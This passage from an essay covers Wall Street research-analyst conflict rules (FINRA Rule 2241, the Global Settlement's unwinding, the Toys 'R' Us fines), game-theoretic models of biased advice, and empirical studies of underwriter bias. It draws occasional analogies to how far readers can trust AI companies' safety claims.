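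**Disclosure in reports.** A report must disclose whether the analyst, or anyone in the analyst's household, has a financial interest in the company, including a bet that its shares will fall. It must state whether the analyst's firm owns 1% or more of the company's shares, has managed a public offering for it or earned banking fees from it in the past twelve months, or expects to seek such fees in the next three months. It must also disclose other payments from the company, and any other material conflict that the analyst, or anyone able to influence the report, knows or has reason to know about.

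A firm may leave out a disclosure that would reveal confidential information about a possible future banking deal. Companies need this exception because a footnote in a research report could otherwise give away a merger. But the exception hides the conflict when the analyst's employer has the most to gain from a favourable report.

The report must also give the percentages of the firm's ratings that amount to buy, hold and sell, and the percentage of companies in each category that were recent banking clients. Most of the disclosures describe a conflict, but these figures come closer to showing bias, because a reader can see whether clients get buy ratings more often than other companies do. They are still only a rough guide, because a bank may have chosen good companies as clients. The figures also cover the whole firm, so the average can hide one research group's record, as it could have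 hidden that of Merrill's internet group.

**Disclosure in public appearances.** Analysts make a public appearance when they recommend or give an opinion on a share before 15 or more people, in an interview with a single journalist, or in a print article. They must disclose household holdings, the firm's stake if it is 1% or more, any pay they have received from the company, and payments and client relationships they know or should know about. The catch-all also applies. They don't have to disclose the ratings percentages, so a television viewer learns less than someone who reads the report.

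**Personal trading.** Rule 2711 stopped analysts from trading a company's shares from 30 days before a report on it until five days after. Rule 2241 replaced this fixed window with a requirement that firms make sure analysts don't profit from knowing about a report before its intended readers have had a reasonable chance to act on it. Analysts still may not trade against their own latest recommendation, although a firm can make exceptions for financial hardship. They also may not receive a company's shares before it goes public if it is in a business they follow. If a firm chooses to ban analysts from holding shares in companies they cover, they can sell what they already own under an approved plan, even while recommending that others buy.

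The old rule barred a firm and its bankers from retaliating against analysts for unfavourable research that might lose the firm a banking relationship. The new rule extends the ban to all employees, and covers research that might harm any of the firm's business interests.

**Quiet periods.** Banks that sell a share offering don't want the price to fall afterward, so their analysts are under particular pressure to be positive. Under Rule 2711, analysts at the banks managing a company's first public offering could not publish research on the company for 40 days, and those at other participating firms for 25. Rule 2241 cut both periods to a minimum of ten days, and cut the wait after a later offering from ten days to three. It also abolished the quiet periods around the end of a lock-up, the period in which insiders have agreed not to sell. Banks that underwrote Anthropic's offering in November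 2026 therefore had to wait ten days before publishing. Under the old rule, the lead banks would have had to wait until nearly the end of December. Analysts may comment sooner on significant news if the firm's legal or compliance staff approve.

FINRA tightened some rules at the same time. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-30* (2015) explains that bankers can no longer check a draft report, even for factual errors, and that firms can no longer send research early to favoured customers. But firms no longer have to attest every year that they have procedures for following the rule.

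### Who falls outside it

Rule 2241 binds brokerage firms and the people who work for them. It does not cover analysts at mutual funds or hedge funds unless their employer is also a FINRA member. It also does not cover writers of independent newsletters, or journalists and company executives, whatever shares the latter two own.

Rule 2241 also exempts brokerage firms' commentary on economic, political or market conditions, their advice to hold more or less of a whole sector, and anything they send to fewer than 15 people. A brokerage's economist could therefore predict that AI will transform the economy, and recommend technology shares in general, without making any of the disclosures the rule requires.

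A firm is partly exempt from the rules if, over the previous three years, it has managed no more than ten banking deals a year on average and earned no more than $5 million a year from them. It can then let bankers supervise analysts and set the research budget, but it must still shield analysts from pressure and may not pay them for specific deals. In 2012, Congress ended the quiet periods for emerging growth companies, a legal category for smaller companies that have recently gone public.

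Bond analysts had no conflict rule of their own until 2015, although one who covered Enron's debt had testified that she felt pressure from her superiors not to criticise the company, an important banking client. Rule 2242, which WilmerHale (2015) described as tiered, now sets full requirements for bond research that ordinary investors receive and exempts research written only for qualifying institutions from many of them. Regulators assumed that professional investors could allow for a conflict themselves.

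### How the settlement came apart

The Global Settlement's addendum provided that after about five years the SEC would normally agree to change any remaining term, subject to court approval, unless it thought the change was against the public interest. In August 2009 the banks told the court that the whole addendum should go, but they asked for less because the SEC wanted to keep parts of it. On March 15, 2010, the court approved every change they had requested except one, which would have let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a chaperone. The court said this would undermine the separation between them.

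Most of the terms the court removed had counterparts in Rule 2711. The table shows what happened to the main terms and what Rule 2241 now requires of all firms.

| Global Settlement term | Tool | 2010 court order | Rule 2241 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay based on banking revenue | Separation | Removed | No pay for specific deals or for contributions to banking |
| No pitching | Separation | Removed | Same ban |
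| Physical separation | Separation | Kept | Barriers or other safeguards that the firm designs |
| Bankers have no say in which companies analysts cover | Separation | Kept | Bankers may give views, but research managers decide |
| Chaperoned contact between analysts and bankers | Separation | Kept | No general requirement |
| First-page warning | Disclosure | Kept | Specific conflicts, on the front page or with a pointer to them |
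| Quarterly file of ratings and forecasts | Disclosure | Removed | Price chart in each report, marked with past ratings |
| Free independent research | None of the four | Already expired | No requirement |

Two of the replacements were weaker than the originals. The settlement had banned pay based on banking revenue in general, but Rule 2241 requires a firm to disclose when an analyst's pay depends partly on that revenue, which suggests that some such pay is still possible. A chart inside each report also replaced a downloadable file, though the file was much more useful for comparing hundreds of analysts.

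The GAO recommended in 2012 that the SEC formally assess whether the surviving terms should apply to the whole industry. SEC staff told the GAO that some other firms already followed them voluntarily. FINRA officials thought it unfair to impose the costs on firms, especially small ones, that regulators had never accused of anything. Rule 2241, adopted three years later, limited bankers' influence over budgets and coverage but included no general chaperone requirement.

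The banks returned to court in June and December 2025. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, they argued that the settlement barred harmless contacts that Rule 2241 allows, such as a banker asking an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call or passing on a client's request for an introduction. On December 5 the SEC (2025) consented to ending the remaining undertakings, saying it believed the change was in the public interest. Uyeda also blamed the settlement for a decline in research on smaller companies since 2004, writing that the timing was "not a coincidence". Later studies test the reforms' side effects more carefully than by comparing dates.

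The federal court in Manhattan then approved the changes, according to FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook. The special terms had ended by the time FINRA discussed its research rules with member firms in January 2026.

### Levitt, Cook and the Toys "R" Us offering

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, objected in a *Wall Street Journal* article of December 2025, *The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again*. He argued that analysts still needed the settlement's protection, especially the chaperone, though he had never thought the settlement strong enough. Soon after the banks settled, he said in an interview with Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* that it meant little without a complete separation of research and banking.

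Cook, in *Time to Move On*, answered that Rule 2241 manages the same conflicts and applies to more than 250 firms besides those still under the settlement. It also covers conflicts unrelated to banking. He wrote that firms can still use chaperones where they see a need, and that since the settlement, regulators had brought all their cases on analyst research under the general rules rather than the settlement.

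They also disagreed about a case Levitt had cited, in which an analyst at a bank outside the settlement improperly solicited business from a company planning to go public. Cook did not name the company and dated the offering to 2014, but his account matches the Toys "R" Us case, in which the banks competed for the work in 2010 and FINRA announced its fines in December 2014.

In April 2010 Toys "R" Us and its private equity owners invited ten banks to compete for a role in its share offering. They asked each bank's analyst to present separately on May 5, to check whether the analyst's view of the company's value matched the bankers'. Each bank understood that its analyst's performance would be a key factor in whether it was hired. FINRA found that all ten had used their analysts to solicit business and had explicitly or implicitly offered favourable research. It fined them $43.5 million in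 total, from $2.5 million for Needham to $5 million each for five of the others. The banks neither admitted nor denied the charges, and the offering never took place.

The law firm Davis Polk thought FINRA had read its own rules broadly. It wrote that no analyst had attended the bankers' pitch meetings or explicitly promised favourable research. FINRA treated the time from when a company announces that it wants a deal until it chooses its banks as a "solicitation period". During that period, analysts may talk to the company only to carry out due diligence, which means checking facts about it. On this reading, even an analyst's general view on valuation counts as a pitch.

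Of the ten banks, all but Barclays, Wells Fargo and Needham were among the twelve that had signed the Global Settlement. Cook concluded that the settlement had not prevented the misconduct by the banks it covered, and that FINRA had been able to punish the others without it.

He is right that the case gives Levitt little support, but it is also a poor test of the settlement. The court had deleted the settlement's own ban on pitching on March 15, 2010, seven weeks before the presentations, because Rule 2711 contained the same ban. On May 5 all ten banks were under the same pitching rule, and they all broke it. The settlement still required a chaperone when analysts talked to bankers, but FINRA's main complaint concerned what analysts told Toys "R" Us. Chaperones may still have had a chance to help, because the company wanted a combined view from research and banking, and nine of the banks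 supplied a valuation. If lawyers sat in while analysts and bankers prepared it, they did not stop the pitch.

Cook's point that regulators never brought a case under the settlement is also ambiguous, since a rule can go unused because firms obey it or because nobody enforces it. Researchers have compared settling banks' ratings with other banks' over many years, which is a better test than looking at one offering. The practical difference between the two regimes is easier to see, because an examiner can check whether a compliance officer was in the room but has to judge whether a firm's own safeguards are "reasonably designed".

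### FINRA's next revision

FINRA may loosen the general rule next. *Form Meets Function* (2025), from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the industry's main trade group, proposes replacing several specific disclosures with a standard statement that the firm may do business with the company or own its shares. The firm would add details only where it decides that a conflict is material. The proposal would also drop the requirements for a price chart and front-page placement, as well as the disclosure about pay from banking revenue, which SIFMA argues is unnecessary because the rules already forbid such pay.

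The complaint about clutter has some support from brokerage firms, which told the GAO that the volume and complexity of the disclosures had made them less useful, and from investors' groups, which agreed that the disclosures don't show how large a conflict is. But a standard statement would show even less, because it would be the same whether a bank had earned millions from the company or nothing. The argument about pay depends on reading the ban as covering all pay linked to banking revenue, but the ban's wording covers pay for specific deals and for contributions to the banking business.

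Section 501 limits how far FINRA can relax its research rules, because it requires specific disclosures. The SEC has also interpreted the act as requiring firms to put those disclosures in the research report itself, which blocked an earlier plan to move the details to a website. FINRA said in October 2026 that it aimed to streamline the research rules "consistent with applicable statutes". Nine months after the January roundtable, it was still gathering views and had not filed a proposed research rule with the SEC.

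## What economic theory predicts about disclosure, separation and penalties

Economists have modelled biased advice since the early 1980s. In the basic model, one person has information that another needs for a decision, and the two want slightly different outcomes. The adviser can say anything without direct consequences, and the listener reasons perfectly. Real listeners don't, but the models are still useful because disclosure, separation and penalties each change a different number in them, and because in some versions a disclosure rule leaves the listener worse off.

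### How a known conflict makes advice vaguer

Suppose an analyst knows how good a company is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a customer has to decide how many shares to buy. The customer wants the purchase to match the company's quality. The analyst's employer wants the company's banking business, so the analyst would like the customer to buy as though the company were 0.1 better than it is.

If customers took every score at face value, the analyst would add 0.1 to each one. Customers who knew this would subtract 0.1, the analyst would have to add more, and exact scores would soon mean nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that rough labels can still be informative when exact scores are not. An analyst who would raise a 0.2 to 0.3 won't call that company "good" if customers take "good" to mean 0.65, because they would then buy far more than even the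 analyst wants.

In symbols, let θ be the company's quality, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and let *a* be the amount the customer buys. The customer's loss is (a − θ)² and the analyst's is (a − θ − b)², where *b* is the gap between what the two of them want. A customer who knows only that θ lies in some band does best to pick its midpoint. An analyst whose company sits exactly on the line between two bands must not care which label to use, or analysts just to one side of the line would switch labels. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, reduces this condition to a rule for the dividing lines:

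θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each band is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. The analyst's language is precise about bad companies and vague about good ones, where the analyst is tempted to exaggerate.

With b = 0.1, the rule allows two bands, one from 0 to 0.3 and one from 0.3 to 1. The table below applies the same rule to other gaps. Its last column is the share of the customer's uncertainty (the variance of θ) that the labels remove.

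| Gap in interests, b | Most labels that can carry meaning | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (every company gets the same label) | 0% |

The customer in this model knows about the conflict, allows for it, and is right on average. The harm is lost information, which hurts the analyst too, because both do better when the labels are more informative. A separation rule that cut the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 would more than double what the customer learns, even if the customer knew no more about the conflict than before.

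The theory doesn't guarantee even this much. There is always another outcome, called babbling, in which readers ignore everything and speakers therefore have no reason to say anything useful. Sobel and Crawford thought it natural to expect the most informative outcome instead, and later theorists have given that some formal support. Their proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected without changing the theorem.

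### Readers who don't know the speaker's incentives

Merrill's customers in 2000 could not see which of its analysts were under pressure from the bankers. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) models this situation. Some analysts want to inform investors, others want to push the price up, and investors can't tell which are which. In the model, any such doubt, however small, prevents analysts from passing on everything they know. The model also produces coarse rating scales like the ones brokerages use, so a scale of buy, hold and sell need not be a sign of laziness or house style.

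Morgan and Stocken also found that, under certain conditions, an honest analyst can credibly report bad news but never good news. Investors discount every "buy", including honest ones, because an analyst trying to raise the price would also say "buy". A "sell" is more credible because such an analyst has no reason to fake one.

This depends on investors knowing which way an analyst is likely to be biased. Merrill downgraded GoTo on the morning the company announced other underwriters, so even bad news could come from a grudge. In AI, people can have an interest in either reassuring or alarming claims, so a reader can't assume that either kind is one nobody would fake.

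Doubt about incentives can change what honest people say as well. Chung and Harbaugh studied a salesperson who recommends one of two products to a customer who may buy neither. If the customer knows that one product carries a higher commission, the customer partly discounts a recommendation for it. If the customer only suspects this, the biased salesperson lies more, and the unbiased one starts recommending the other product to look unbiased. A researcher at an AI company who criticises the company a little more harshly than the evidence warrants, to prove independence, would be doing the same thing. I don't know how common this is, but anyone who looked only for bias in the company's favour would miss it.

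Meng (2012), in *Analyst Reputation, Communication and Information Acquisition*, extended this kind of model to the research analysts do before they speak. When some analysts may lean towards optimism, one possible outcome is that only those whose interests match the investors' gather information. A conflict of interest can therefore reduce how much research analysts do, as well as how candid they are.

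Some claims are credible even when the speaker has an obvious stake. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller with two goods cares only about making a sale, so general praise for the goods is worthless. But the seller can credibly say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. By the same reasoning, an AI company's statement that one of its models is riskier than another deserves more trust than its statement that both are safe. This trust is fragile, because if the seller earns slightly more on one good, that difference may decide the recommendation.

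### Discounting a claim that a system is safe

Discounting a conflicted speaker's claims takes simpler arithmetic than these models. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the AI systems of some kind are safe. Honest speakers say "this is safe" about all the safe ones and none of the others. A conflicted speaker also says it about 60% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, the conflicted speaker makes the claim about 50 that are safe and 30 that aren't. A reader who knows this should give the claim a probability of 50/80, or 0.625, of being true.

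A reader who assumes that the speaker stretches the truth in only 10% of the unsafe cases gets 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91. If *s* is the share of systems that are safe and *f* is the share of unsafe ones that the speaker calls safe, the general formula is:

P(safe, given the claim) = s / (s + (1 − s) × f)

Disclosure could correct the gap between 0.91 and 0.625, and that gap can change a decision. A hospital that would install the system only if it were at least 80% sure would install it if it took the claim at face value, but not if it knew about the conflict of interest.

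Disclosure can help honest speakers too. Suppose half the speakers are honest, half are conflicted, and the hospital can't tell which is which. On average the speakers call 30% of unsafe systems safe, so the hospital gives any claim of safety a 0.77 probability of being true and refuses everybody. If the conflicted speakers had to identify themselves, the hospital could trust the others completely.

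But an audience needs to know two things that a bare statement of interest leaves out, and the first is the direction of the bias. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and a speaker whose income depends on alarm calls every unsafe system dangerous and 60% of the safe ones too. When this speaker says "dangerous", the probability that it's true is 0.625, but when the speaker says "safe", the system is certainly safe. A reader told only that the speaker "has a financial interest in AI" might mistakenly discount the reassurance.

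The other is the rough size. The right belief is 0.91 at f = 10%, 0.77 at 30%, and 0.5 at 100%, which is the reader's starting belief. A reader who learns of a conflict and assumes f is 100% when it is really 10% ends up 0.41 too low, while the credulous reader in the first example was 0.28 too high. So a disclosure that gives no idea of size can leave a reader further from the truth than no disclosure would.

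The buy, hold and sell percentages that brokerages must print come closest to giving the size. If a speaker calls 80 systems out of 100 safe, a reader who knows that half are safe can work out that f is 60%. Ratings of companies that aren't banking clients offer a rough substitute for knowing the true share. AI safety claims have no such benchmark, since people disagree about how many systems are dangerous.

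Readers also differ in how much of this they do. *The Economics of Advice* (2011), a model meant to guide the regulation of retail finance, assumes an adviser who can't be sure how shrewd the investor is. The adviser may exaggerate to sway credulous investors, which makes the advice less useful to shrewd ones too.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Mandatory disclosure can do harm even when every reader reasons perfectly. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared a rule that forces an expert to reveal a bias with having no rule, and found that in many cases both the expert and the person taking the advice do better without the rule.

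In a simple example, two kinds of commentator are equally common, and both know how dangerous an AI system is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Alarmists want the reader to act as though the danger were 0.3 higher than it is, and reassurers as though it were 0.3 lower.

If everyone must disclose which kind they are, the gap in interests is above 0.25 and no message carries any information, as in the last row of the table. For example, an alarmist looking at a harmless system wants the reader to settle on 0.3. Readers would take "low danger" from a known alarmist to mean almost 0, and "high danger" to mean about 0.5. Since 0.5 is closer to 0.3, the alarmist says "high", and so does every other alarmist, however dangerous the system is.

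Without disclosure, alarmists say "high" when the danger is above 0.2, and reassurers say it only when the danger is above 0.8. The average danger is then 0.66 when the label is "high" and 0.34 when it is "low". The alarmist with the harmless system now says "low", because that brings the reader's estimate to 0.34, almost exactly what the alarmist wants. The two labels remove about 31% of the reader's uncertainty, whereas with disclosure they removed none.

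This example counts against asking AI commentators to declare their interests, but I wouldn't give it much weight. It assumes large conflicts, two evenly balanced camps, and readers who know that balance and reason from it without error. It also leaves out disinterested speakers, who would gain from disclosure because readers could then believe them fully. Still, it suggests that disclosure should help most where conflicts are small or only some speakers have one. If everyone has a large stake, disclosure may just teach readers to distrust everybody.

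*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) gives a different warning, based on a model in which the expert can stay silent. An expert may say nothing because they know nothing or because they know something unwelcome. If the reader has learned that the expert leans towards optimism, silence looks like hidden bad news. When the expert is actually uninformed, that inference is wrong and makes the reader's decision too pessimistic. In this model, disclosure hurts the reader when the expert's bias is small. Readers could misinterpret the silence of an evaluator known to be friendly to a developer in the same way if the evaluator had no results yet.

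### When conflicts do little harm

Hamid Mehran and René Stulz reviewed the research on banks in *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions* (2007). They concluded that conflicts are everywhere, that several forces limit the damage, and that customers can even benefit from a conflict. Two of those forces, reputation and competition, work only under certain conditions.

*Conflicts of Interest, Information Provision and Competition in Banking* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2004) models a firm that both advises customers and sells to them, and loses reputation each time a lie leads to a sale. In an invented example, a monopoly sells a pension worth $100 to the 40% of customers it suits and $60 to everyone else, and only the firm knows which customers it suits. If the firm tells every customer that the pension suits them, they ignore the advice and pay what it is worth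 on average, $76. If the firm is honest, it can sell to everyone at $60. Lying earns $16 more per customer and misleads 60% of them, so it is profitable as long as each lie costs the firm less than about $27 in lost reputation.

If the pension instead suits 60% of customers, its average value rises to $84. Lying then earns the firm $24 more per customer than honesty and misleads only 40% of customers, so reputation would keep the firm honest only if each lie cost it at least $60. At $30 per lie, the first firm tells the truth and this one doesn't. Having a good reputation to protect therefore doesn't guarantee honesty, and a firm whose product suits most people has less reason to be honest with the rest.

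Bolton and colleagues find that competition between two sellers changes the result because it shrinks the profit from lying. Each firm does better by steering away customers its product doesn't suit and charging more to those it does. A small reputational penalty for lying is then enough to make both firms fully honest. A monopoly that sells both products is also honest, since telling customers the truth doesn't lose it a sale. Bolton and colleagues present this as a challenge to the conventional view that only independent institutions give credible information.

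I think the model applies poorly to stock analysts. In the model, the person who gets the advice pays for it. On Wall Street the companies paid the banks, so the banks competed to please them, as the ten that pitched to Toys "R" Us did. An evaluator that AI developers hire is in the same position as those banks, whereas a developer selling to hospitals is closer to the firm in the model.

*Conflict or Credibility* (Spindler, 2006) defended analysts' conflicts of interest on Wall Street. A company about to sell shares may have good news that it can't safely publish, because securities law makes it liable for what it tells investors. An analyst's favourable report, given in exchange for underwriting business, could pass this news on. Spindler therefore saw the conflicted research as a credible signal that gave investors information they lacked.

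This kind of signal works only if weak companies can't get it. The vetoes the SEC described at Merrill support Spindler's argument, but the GoTo rating shows that a favourable report could depend very little on the analyst's real view.

### When shading a claim pays

Cheap-talk models assume that speakers face no penalty for false statements. Models at the other extreme assume that speakers can withhold information but can't lie, as if an auditor checked every document. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most earlier work into these two groups. Regulation falls between them, because speakers can lie but are penalized for it.

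For a speaker who thinks only about money, shading a claim pays when:

G > p × F + L

Here *G* is the gain from shading, *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty if caught, and *L* is the reputation the speaker expects to lose. For example, an analyst may be deciding whether to publish a rating they don't believe. The amounts below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | G | p | F | L | p × F + L | Does shading pay? |
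|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on false ratings, weak enforcement | 2.0 | 5% | 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Same ban, stronger enforcement | 2.0 | 20% | 10 | 0.3 | 2.3 | No |
| Penalty tripled, weak enforcement | 2.0 | 5% | 30 | 0.3 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Pay cut off from banking, weak enforcement | 0.5 | 5% | 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | No |

The ban is worded identically in the first two rows, but it stops the analyst only in the second. Someone studying only one of these regimes would conclude that such rules fail or that they work, depending on which one they studied. This is a reason to be careful with the Wall Street evidence, because the rules arrived together with Spitzer's investigations, when analysts had just learned that prosecutors read email.

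Certification mainly raises *p*, because a signed statement makes a lie easier to prove. Disclosure has two opposing effects. If readers discount what a conflicted speaker says, shading persuades fewer of them and *G* falls. But a speaker who has declared the conflict can later argue that everybody was warned, which may reduce *L*.

Merrill's $100 million penalty was less than the $115 million or so that Blodget thought his group's deals had brought in during a single year. That figure is revenue before expenses, and many of the deals would have happened anyway, but a bank that had foreseen the exact fine might still have decided that it could afford it. Blodget paid $4 million, which at a 5% chance of detection is an expected cost of only $200,000. His permanent ban from the industry was probably the larger deterrent, because it took away his future earnings there.

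AI capability claims are often testable, so *p* can be high and a modest fine may be enough. For a claim that a model poses a low risk, *p* may be close to zero, which makes penalties of almost any size weak. A separation rule has an advantage in such cases because an inspector can enforce it by reading the pay contract, without establishing whether the claim is true. But the inspector will miss whatever the contract leaves out, such as the hope of a future job or shares the speaker already owns.

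### What the models predict

In theory, disclosing a conflict of interest should help only readers who respond by discounting the claim, and only if they weren't already discounting it correctly. Investors' behaviour before the reforms can show whether they were, a question Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) ask in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* According to *Analysts, Incentives, and Exaggeration*, earlier laboratory experiments found that speakers lie less than the models predict and that listeners trust them more than they should. If listeners are that trusting, disclosure could help more than models with perfect readers predict, provided the listeners know how to use it.

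Separation lowers the gain from shading a rating, so it should narrow the difference between affiliated and other analysts' ratings of the same stock even at banks that nobody investigates. Penalties deter only people who expect to be caught, so their effect should be strongest where enforcement is visible and should fade if regulators lose interest. If affiliation bias fell by the same amount at sanctioned and unsanctioned banks, the general rules or the mood after the crash would explain the drop better than the Global Settlement.

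## Price and trading records from before the reforms

Economists were measuring affiliation bias years before Spitzer published Merrill's emails, because ratings and share prices leave a dated record. These records bear on whether conflicts biased what analysts published and whether that bias misled anyone.

### Underwriters' recommendations

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, followed 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They collected the recommendations brokerages sent to First Call, an electronic service for professional investors, during each company's first year on the market. Of the 214 "buy" ratings, 112 came from the lead underwriter (the bank that ran the offering) and 102 from other firms. The table gives the average excess return, which is the stock's return minus the return of companies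 of similar size.

| Period | Lead underwriter's "buy" | Another firm's "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the rating | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the rating | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| The following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend a stock after its price had slipped, which looks like an attempt to prop it up. They also acted quickly, with lead underwriters issuing 75 "buy" ratings in the first two months after the offerings, compared with 50 from all other firms combined.

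Underwriters' analysts picked stocks that did 18 percentage points worse over the year than other analysts' picks. The gap was still 15.5 points after Michaely and Womack allowed for company size, industry and timing. Underwriters investigate a company before selling its shares, so their analysts might have known more, but better-informed analysts should have picked better stocks. Spindler's defence of conflicted research depends on something like this informational advantage.

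Of the stocks that underwriters recommended, 41% beat similar-sized companies over the next year, against 51% for other firms' picks. The study's most persuasive comparison is within each bank. For 12 of the 14 biggest underwriters, the bank's recommendations of newly public companies did better when another bank had underwritten the company than when it had done so itself. A difference in skill can't explain that, since the same research departments produced both sets of recommendations. However, the sample is small and covers only two years, and newly public companies' shares are very volatile.

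Hsiou-Wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998) studied listed companies that were selling more shares. They too found that underwriters' analysts gave more favourable ratings than other analysts did, although their forecasts of near-term earnings were not generally higher. Share prices also fell further after a "hold" from an underwriter's analyst than after one from another analyst, apparently because investors read it as a "sell".

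Larger samples also show that affiliated analysts gave more favorable ratings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar examined 121,130 recommendations from 1993 to 2002, about 9% of them from affiliated analysts. On a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), unaffiliated analysts averaged 3.76, and affiliated analysts averaged around 4 or more. Fewer than 250 of the affiliated analysts' 11,017 recommendations were "sell" or "strong sell." The gap hardly changed when the comparison included only companies that had recently issued shares or bonds.

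Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, measured the conflict by the share of revenue that 232 brokerage firms earned from investment banking, and matched it to more than 110,000 recommendations from 1994 to 2003. The average share was about 14%. When a firm's share was 12 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the chance that its analyst would rate a stock above the consensus rose by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of about 26%. The effect was larger during the bubble than after it. Still, it was modest, and probably much smaller than someone who had read only the Blodget emails would have guessed.

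### Whether optimism won banking business

The usual account is that analysts flattered companies and the companies rewarded the analysts' banks. *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates* (Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, 2003) tested whether companies rewarded the banks, using 16,625 US share and bond offerings from December 1993 to June 2002.

For each offering they compared the banks that won the job with active rivals that did not. A bank with a long relationship with a company is more likely both to cover its stock and to win its next deal, so a simple comparison would mislead. To account for this, they first estimated which banks would cover the company, then how bullish each analyst would be, given the analyst's reputation and the fees at stake. They then tested whether that predicted optimism made the bank more likely to win.

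Aggressive ratings did not help banks win underwriting business, for either shares or bonds. The amount of the company's past business a bank had handled mattered far more, and past lending helped to a lesser extent. Ljungqvist and colleagues concluded that less reputable investment banks had lost credibility by issuing aggressive ratings and had still lost business to commercial banks. In later work, which Agrawal and Chen cite, the same researchers found one exception. Optimism did help a bank win a junior role, as co-manager, when a commercial bank was leading the deal.

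This is hard to reconcile with the Toys "R" Us contest, in which every bank believed its analyst's performance would help decide the winner. One possible explanation is that the study measured optimism relative to other banks. If a poor rating ruled a bank out and nearly every competitor avoided giving one, extra enthusiasm would gain nothing, but the pressure to avoid a "sell" would be just as strong.

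Analysts could also gain from deals that their ratings had not won. Michaely and Womack cite press reports that analysts who helped attract underwriting received bonuses two to four times as large as other analysts' bonuses. An analyst could therefore expect a large gain even when the bank gained nothing.

### Chosen by clients or changed by them

None of these records shows what an analyst believed. An underwriter's analyst may overrate a company to please the bankers, or may sincerely think too well of it. Sincere error could arise because the company hired the bank that liked it most, which will often be the bank that overvalued it. It could also arise because an analyst who helped to sell the shares at $18 is unable to see them as a bad buy at $14.

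Michaely and Womack acknowledged that their evidence could not separate these explanations, so they asked investment professionals about the findings. Of the 26 who replied, 23 thought that banks were protecting client relationships, and only three thought the analysts were sincere. Ten of the 13 investment bankers were among the 23, even though they were judging their own industry. But 26 opinions about other people's motives are weak evidence, particularly since press coverage may have influenced them.

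The mandate study offers some indirect evidence. If companies chose banks for their analysts' sincere enthusiasm, banks with more enthusiastic analysts should have won more deals, and they didn't. Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2005), in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, therefore count this result against the selection theory. The result can't rule the theory out for first public offerings, though, because a company has no published ratings before its shares are listed and can only go by what analysts say in private.

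Their own study, of 6,337 companies from 1994 to 2000, found that the same analyst gave more cautious ratings to stocks that institutions mostly owned. This is harder to explain by sincere optimism. Institutions decide which brokerages get their trading commissions and vote in the annual polls that shape analysts' pay, so analysts have more to lose by misleading them. Conflicts still tilted ratings, but less so where readers could punish the analyst.

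A neater test compares an analyst's recommendation with the earnings forecast the same analyst publishes at about the same time. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, reasoned that a sincere optimist would be too positive in both. An analyst who wanted small investors to buy would inflate the recommendation, which small investors follow, and leave the forecast alone. They found that the second pattern was common, and more so where incentives were worse. The pattern doesn't clearly reveal an analyst's motives, because companies like to beat forecasts and an analyst may lower one as a favour, though that isn't sincere either.

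### Whether investors saw through it

Agrawal and Chen used price movements to test whether investors were naive about analysts' conflicts of interest. If investors understand the conflicts, an upgrade from a heavily conflicted analyst should move the price less than other upgrades, and a downgrade, being more credible, should move it more than other downgrades. If investors are naive, the size of the conflict should not affect the price reaction on the day, and they should lose money over the following months as a result.

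Prices fitted the first prediction. A stock that analysts raised to "strong buy" gained about 2.4% over three days on average. The gain was 0.31 points smaller when the firm's banking share was one standard deviation higher. When analysts dropped a stock from "strong buy", it lost about 4.3%, and the loss was 0.42 points larger for the same increase in banking share. There was also less trading on conflicted upgrades and more on conflicted downgrades. Over the next year, a stock's performance was not reliably related to the size of the conflict.

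Agrawal and Chen found that investors kept discounting analysts' recommendations even during the bubble of 1996 to 2000. But investors did not discount recommendations from the ten banks that settled in 2003 any more heavily than those from other firms. Either those banks were not unusually biased, or investors could not tell which firms were most biased.

Prices mostly reflect the trades of investors with a lot of money, so they can't show which investors are being fooled. Malmendier and Shanthikumar therefore used records of individual trades on the New York Stock Exchange, treating trades under $20,000 as those of individuals and trades over $50,000 as those of institutions, and ignoring those in between. They classed a trade as a purchase if the buyer had demanded immediate execution and as a sale if the seller had. They then looked for unusual buying or selling on the day of a recommendation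 and the day after.

| Unaffiliated analyst's rating | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sell | Sell |

Large traders treated each rating as one level lower than stated, while small traders took ratings literally. Large traders discounted a "buy" or "strong buy" further if it came from an affiliated analyst, but small traders responded to it just as they did to one from an unaffiliated analyst.

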